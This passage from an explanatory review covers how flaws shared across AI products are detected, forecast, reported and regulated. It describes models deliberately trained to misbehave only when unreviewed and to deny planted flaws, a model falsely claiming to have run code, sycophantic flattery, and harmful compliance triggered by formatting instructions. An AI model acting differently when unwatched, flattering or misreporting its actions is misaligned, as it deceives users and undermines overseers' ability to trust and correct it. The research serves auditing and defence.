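It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang tested the 1,089 reports they could check against the program's actual behaviour, and 60% failed. They had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the program. A hospital would receive about eleven checkable reports per audit and would have to find the one that mattered.

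The 96% is unlikely to carry over to language models. These programs take 25 facts about a patient and return one number, so an auditor can vary each fact in turn. No one can list everything a person might type into a chatbot. The required answer format also listed three kinds of problem, the same three that Liu and Yang had planted. They also wrote a short program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24 without a language model.

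### Flaws that appear only in certain conditions

Ordinary tests miss a flaw that appears only with a secret trigger because the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger. Running more tests doesn't help unless one of them contains it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied a milder version of the problem. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One of the models, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers in that situation. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the misbehaviour, collecting 100 answers per model for each, and none distinguished these models from clean ones.

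An alternative is to fine-tune a copy of the model on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, letting only a small fraction of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than a clean one. For most of the five behaviours tested, the gap between the two was widest when 3–10% of the weights could change. Neither model learned the behaviour when too few weights could change, and both learned it when too many could.

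The method also worked on flaws that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it had no way to run. When 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score when all of them could change. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to provoke.

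This could help find shared flaws because the tester doesn't need to know which application brings the flaw out. But the tester must know what the flaw looks like and be able to fine-tune the model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Ordinary conditions can also trigger a flaw. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a version of the open model OLMo 2 7B that became much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The flaw came from the model's normal training, and nobody had planted it. Standard safety tests usually miss it because they present the harmful request alone. Many applications add formatting instructions to every request, so an application could have this flaw even if the underlying model had passed its safety tests.

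### Forecasting failures from near misses

Even when a model passes a thousand tests, a team may learn something from how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a query produces the unwanted output. For example, a summariser might correctly write "does not show" when there was a one in 10,000 chance that it would leave out the "not". An ordinary test would record a pass without recording that probability.

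The forecast depends on the riskiest queries. Each elicitation probability *p* becomes a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The highest score tends to rise by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Equivalently, if we write *p* as a power of ten, the size of the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 long documents. The riskiest has a 10^-4 probability of losing its "not", and the tenth riskiest has a 10^-6 probability. The tenth riskiest of 1,000 is roughly as risky as we would expect the riskiest of 100 to be. So the exponent went from -6 to -4 when the number of documents grew tenfold, and the team estimates the highest risk in larger sets by dividing the exponent by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase.

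| Documents | Highest probability of losing the "not" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-6, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^-4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^-2.67, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^-1.78, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

These probabilities are invented. The real method fits a line through the ten highest scores instead of using two points. It can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all the documents, which is higher than the chance for the worst document alone because many small risks add up.

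Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the example above, that would allow a true value anywhere from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6. Across all the sample sizes and models in that part of the study, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

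In another experiment, closer to the problem of shared flaws, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that turned one model into assistants for fields such as sales, business and medicine. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these assistants to forecast how likely the worst among 10,000 or more would be to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power. The error in the forecast probability averaged 5 percentage points overall, but 14 in the cases that matter most, where no assistant in the sample had favoured the harmful option. The answers were all multiple-choice, so they may not predict what the assistants would do in actual use.

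A model's provider could make a forecast like this, but the developer of a single assistant has only one set of instructions to test. The provider also needs the probability of each unwanted output. Calculating this for one exact sentence takes little computation, but estimating it across all possible wordings requires generating many answers.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same population as real ones. If the hospital tests only on short notes, it cannot use its riskiest queries to predict failures on long files. The forecast would also miss failures caused by a secret trigger, because queries without the trigger may not come close to failing. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their largest simulated deployments were far smaller than a popular product's daily traffic.

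### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

None of these experiments directly compares a tester who sees one application with a tester who sees several. Researchers could make this comparison by building several products on a model with a planted flaw, then giving some teams one product and other teams all of them. The results so far only suggest that seeing several applications would help, because several planted behaviours appeared in one setting and hardly at all in another.

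Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning can leave a recognisable mark on a model's internal activity. A method may then detect the mark instead of the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the altered model's answers from the original's. A score of 50%, no better than guessing, would mean the answers show no obvious trace of the planting. Auditors in these games also usually know there is something to find, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

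In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones. Researchers often train the model to deny them, whereas ChatGPT flattered users openly and they noticed almost at once. Planted behaviours also vary in strength. For their tests, Kane and colleagues chose seven of the smaller AuditBench models based on how clearly each showed its behaviour. If a model barely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who reports finding no flaw counts as having failed, even though that report describes the model fairly well.

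Most planted flaws are also tendencies, such as flattery or sabotage, that a person can describe in a sentence. Misreading one "not" in a few hundred long documents is a lapse of skill, and the success rates from AuditBench may not predict well the chance of finding it. Researchers could get a better estimate by testing auditing methods on a collection of natural flaws that were discovered without those methods. Qwen's false claims about running code are a start, but the researchers in that experiment already knew which behaviour to test for.

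## Usage data, incident reports and disclosure rules

Natural flaws leave traces in ordinary use. If a model handles ten million requests a day and drops a "not" in one request out of 2,000, it makes the mistake about 5,000 times a day. This produces plenty of evidence, but it is scattered among different companies and people.

### Who sees what

The table shows a typical arrangement, in which an application sends requests to a model on computers run by someone else. Contracts vary, so some companies see more than the table shows and some see less. The last column shows what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can run a copy.

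| | Traffic | Outcomes | Model version | Other applications | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Requests to its own servers, within privacy limits | Rarely | Yes | Accounts and instructions, but not always the purpose | Sees nothing from copies that others run |
| Cloud provider | Volumes and error codes, but contracts usually restrict reading the content | No | Yes, for models it offers as a service | Which customers use which model | May see only rented chips, not the model on them |
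| Application's maker | Its own | Some, through checks and complaints | The name it requested, which may cover several versions | No | Can identify the exact weights, but has to do its own monitoring |
| User | Their own | Often | Seldom | Only those they use | Little change, unless they run the model themselves |
| Regulator | No | Only what people report | Only if a report includes it | Possibly, by comparing reports | May find no company that has the usage data |

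If an AI summariser invents a blood clot, the doctor who spots the error knows the outcome, the summariser's maker can find the request sent to the model, and the model's developer can identify which version answered it. Someone must combine these facts for each application before the errors can be traced to one flaw.

Companies publish little information that would help detect shared flaws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure criteria. On average, they met 25% of the criteria on usage data and 29% of those on impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. All 13 published a log of changes, but six did not disclose how they number and retire versions.

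A company can score high without knowing how people use its model, because on some questions Wan and colleagues gave a point to companies that said they lacked the information and named who held it. Writer scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%, yet both said they lacked key information from the businesses that deploy their models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard similar complaints at three workshops with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one participant as saying of outside companies' applications that "we just don't have visibility". Another called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The workshops collected opinions, so they show which problems practitioners worry about but not how common those problems are.

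Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has tried to establish what developers should publish. Its 2025 report by Tanjaya and Pratt, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, describes four practices. One is sharing usage information, including information about downstream applications. With that information, an outsider could at least count the products that might inherit a flaw.

The follow-up, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 organisations. It describes their public progress as uneven, with more of the disclosure happening in private. Its two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A private report may help a regulator, but the hospital and the shop learn nothing from it unless the regulator warns them.

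### Grouping conversations without reading them

A developer with millions of conversations on its servers can't have people read them all, and often has promised not to. In 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a way round this in *Clio*. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by describing what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
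2. An encoder turns each summary into an embedding, and a clustering program groups summaries whose embeddings are close together.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A language model arranges the groups under broader headings, and another check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Anthropic's analysts see only the groups that remain.

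To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations in several languages on known topics. Clio identified the right topics 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are less focused than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by its own safety filters. The filters had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for CV advice, programmers asking about collecting data from websites, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. A company that ran only a careers service would have seen only the first of these. Grouping conversations let Anthropic compare the filters' errors across unrelated uses, which is close to what finding a shared flaw requires.

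The lost "not" would be harder to find this way, because a summary such as "the user wants an overview of a patient's file" is the same whether the overview is right or wrong. Anthropic could instead have a model check every overview against its source document, but that would cost much more, and a checker built on the same model might miss the same "not".

Clio's data also includes requests far more often than their consequences. In a chat, a user may write "that's wrong, there is no clot", and the complaint becomes part of the conversation. A summariser usually sends one automatic request and stores the answer. If a doctor corrects the answer an hour later in the hospital's own software, the model's developer never finds out. Rao and colleagues cite similar warnings from Tamkin and colleagues that Clio can't establish users' intentions with certainty or observe the full effects of AI on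 society.

Privacy protection can also hide a rare flaw. If analysts may see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, and a developer's sample contains 200 in which the model dropped the word "not", those 200 are too few to appear as a separate group. They will be spread among thousands of ordinary requests for summaries, contracts and refunds.

Later systems have used similar methods. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by the kind of work involved, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, relies on automatic labels so that staff don't have to read messages. *Urania* (2025), by researchers mostly at Google, adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result:

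probability of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding one conversation can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This limit protects a patient whose file is in the data, but it also means that a handful of conversations can't change the result much. A shared flaw may show up in only a handful of conversations in its first weeks.

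### An incident register for the lost "not"

User reports can supply some of the outcomes that conversation logs lack. In a hypothetical register of 4,400 reports about AI applications, someone has read the source documents and marked every "not" that the applications left out.

| | Reports of a lost "not" | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications on model A | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| All other applications | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |

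The share of reports that involve a lost "not" is six times as high for model A as for the other reports. If the shares were the same, we would expect two such reports about model A rather than 12.

Drug regulators use this calculation, which they call the proportional reporting ratio. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but they often don't know how many people took a drug without any trouble, so they can't calculate a side effect's true frequency. Instead, they compare its share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs.

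Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, as a rule of thumb, that a combination of drug and side effect deserves a closer look if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. In one of their examples, 41 of 55 reports about the antibiotic rifabutin described an inflammation of the eye, compared with about 0.13% of reports about other drugs. The lost "not" is well above all three thresholds, with 12 reports, a ratio of 6 and a chi-squared of about 30. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 12.

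A high ratio is a reason to investigate model A, but it does not estimate how often the model fails. It can also be misleading for several reasons.

Reports that omit the model's version can hide a flaw. Suppose the flaw exists only in model A's newest version, which accounts for 100 of the 400 reports. The share for that version is 12% and the ratio is 24, but without version numbers the register shows only the combined ratio of 6. If the older versions had accounted for 1,600 reports instead of 300, the combined share would be 12 out of 1,700, or 0.7%. The ratio would be 1.4 and nobody would investigate. Without version numbers, the register's staff also couldn't tell whether a later version had fixed the problem.

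**Uneven reporting.** An outage on model A might prompt 2,000 extra reports. The lost "not" would then make up 12 of 2,400 reports, or 0.5%, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the flaw was just as common as before. The ratio can also rise without any change in the flaw if a newspaper writes about lost "nots" in model A and readers look for them.

**Unknown usage.** Suppose model A handled 100 million requests and the other models handled 10 million between them. Model A then has 0.12 reports of a lost "not" per million requests, and the others have 2 per million. Model A's rate is about 17 times lower, but the ratio is still 6 because people report so few other problems with model A.

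The example assumes that the reports are marked correctly, which may be the hardest part. Drug regulators have a standard medical vocabulary, so two doctors who see the same rash can file it under the same term. A similar vocabulary of symptoms for AI would split the 12 lost "nots" among several terms.

Checking every combination of model and fault also produces false alarms. With 20 models and 50 kinds of fault there are 1,000 ratios, and roughly 20 of them would be high enough to pass the chi-squared test by chance.

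### What incident databases record

No existing public database is comparable to this register. The AI Incident Database has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the systems implicated. AIAAIC, another public collection, records details such as the system's name, purpose, sector and country. Neither routinely records the exact version of the underlying model or how many people used the product, so a researcher can't calculate a failure rate from either.

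Incident collections also depend on the news. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,705 articles from three collections, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the OECD and AIAAIC. All the articles came from public news media, and the collections define terms such as "incident" and "harm" differently. Popchanovska and colleagues could extract a specific response to the problem from 6,893 of the articles, which is useful for studying how organisations react. The data wouldn't help much with the lost "not", because journalists are unlikely to report a refund that a shop should have refused.

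Even a very complete database of incidents might miss this kind of harm. Rao and colleagues cite other researchers who ask how to record a harm that spreads across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case.

### Telling several developers at once

An outsider who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that current reporting arrangements suit ordinary software better than general-purpose AI. A way past one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, and each company has its own reporting address and rules, if it has any. Some researchers also stay silent because testing a model may violate its terms of use.

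Longpre and colleagues propose three changes:

- Researchers should use a standard report form, with fields such as the system and its version, the circumstances, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it.
- Developers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws, beyond conventional security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith.
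- A coordination centre should pass each report to all the developers and other organisations it may affect.

The centre matters most for shared flaws. If the law firm reported its missing clause to the centre, staff could send the same test document to the makers of ten models, or to the companies with products built on one of them. The report form would also record the version, which the register needs.

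However, the proposal assumes that someone has already found a flaw and can describe it. In the earlier example, four or five of the fifty teams each saw one odd error, and none could have said much about how to reproduce it. A centre that accepted vague reports might notice that five of them involved long documents, but it would then have to separate these from many other vague reports that didn't point to any particular flaw.

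The proposal has also largely not been implemented. Rao and colleagues list the lack of a central body for reports as a continuing gap, and workshop participants were still unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability.

### What the law requires companies to report

Most AI risk management is voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices. The table covers the main reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York.

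| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Do many small failures with one cause qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority, normally within 15 days | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Usually not, unless one of them is serious or they breach those laws |
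| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office; the Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | The same harms; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | No |
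| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Largely the same as in California | No |

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

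Most of these rules don't cover the lost "not". The refund assistant and the contract tool are probably not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so their makers would not have to report the error. The summariser might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, but a doctor who notices the invented blood clot and deletes it prevents the serious harm that would trigger a report.

A shared flaw in hiring software could be different, because recruitment tools are on the Act's high-risk list and discrimination can breach laws that protect fundamental rights. Thousands of rejections that look unremarkable individually might therefore qualify, but only if somebody compares them and finds the discrimination.

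The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to addressing patterns. When signatories report a serious incident, they should include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. They should also make it easier for customers and users to report serious incidents to them. If a patient came to serious harm, 5,000 corrected summaries could therefore become part of the developer's report, but the Code doesn't require the developer to report them otherwise.

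California's definition of a catastrophic risk almost explicitly excludes accumulated harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve something like help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. The public can submit reports too, but under the same definitions.

Disclosure rules can cover small failures. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers have to report a statistically significant increase in *non-serious* incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. If the hospital's summariser is a medical device, its maker may have to report a rise in invented diagnoses. But each manufacturer counts incidents only for its own device. If three companies' summarisers run on the same model, a flaw in that model could increase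 incidents in all three without any one increase being statistically significant.

### How finance keeps track of common suppliers

Financial authorities have worried about shared suppliers for longer, because many banks use the same few cloud companies. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, each financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and give it to the authorities. For important services, the register also covers subcontractors, so a supervisor can find out that two banks with different chatbot vendors depend on the same subcontractor.

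European supervisors used these registers to identify suppliers that the financial system could not easily do without. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which brought all 19 under direct oversight. None was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Firms also have to report major technology incidents. They have to treat several minor incidents as one major incident if these happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the threshold. If a bank's loan assistant misread "does not" in April, May and July, the bank would have to assess the three incidents together before deciding whether to report them.

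This combination of a supplier register and a rule for adding up incidents is the nearest working equivalent of what tracking a shared flaw would require, but it has gaps. Each bank adds up only its own incidents, so if three banks each had one error from a lost "not", none of them would have anything to add up. The supplier register records companies and contracts but not which version of a model ran on a given day. And a bank can apply the rule only after the difficult work of establishing that three errors share a cause.

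Supervision of AI suppliers is quite new. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked data.

Other sectors could adopt a similar register fairly easily, since it mostly requires companies to list what they buy. Health authorities, for example, could keep one for hospitals. The paperwork probably isn't worthwhile for a shop's refund assistant, so a flaw that appeared mainly in shops would remain hard to trace.

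### What disclosure costs

More sharing would make shared flaws easier to find, but it would also do some harm, because the document an investigator needs may be a patient's file or a confidential contract. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya's point that developers may not legally be able to share logs containing personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of an incident may identify the person involved. Privacy limits slowed Anthropic's own engineers when they searched for the 2025 bugs in Claude.

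Investigators can avoid some of this by sharing a test instead of the evidence. The hospital could write an artificial patient file that triggers the same mistake and send that to the law firm's supplier. To do this, the hospital must first understand the mistake well enough to reproduce it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold this information. A list of the applications built on a model identifies its developer's customers, and a record of model versions and failures would interest competitors and perhaps lawyers for people who were harmed. Participants in the NIST workshops said that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Confidential reporting reduces this problem, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the operators of other applications then have to rely on the state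 to warn them.

Attackers may learn about a weakness from a public report before anyone has repaired it. Security researchers therefore usually tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would output some of its training data when asked to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after 90 days. They also sent a draft to the creators of the open models they had studied.

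When a flaw is shared, more people need to know about it before publication, and any of them could leak it. A ninety-day wait before publication may also be too short if each company that built a product around the faulty component has to repair its own copy, as with CLIP's encoders. For open-weight models there may be no good publication date, because nobody knows who has downloaded the old weights and some copies will never be repaired.
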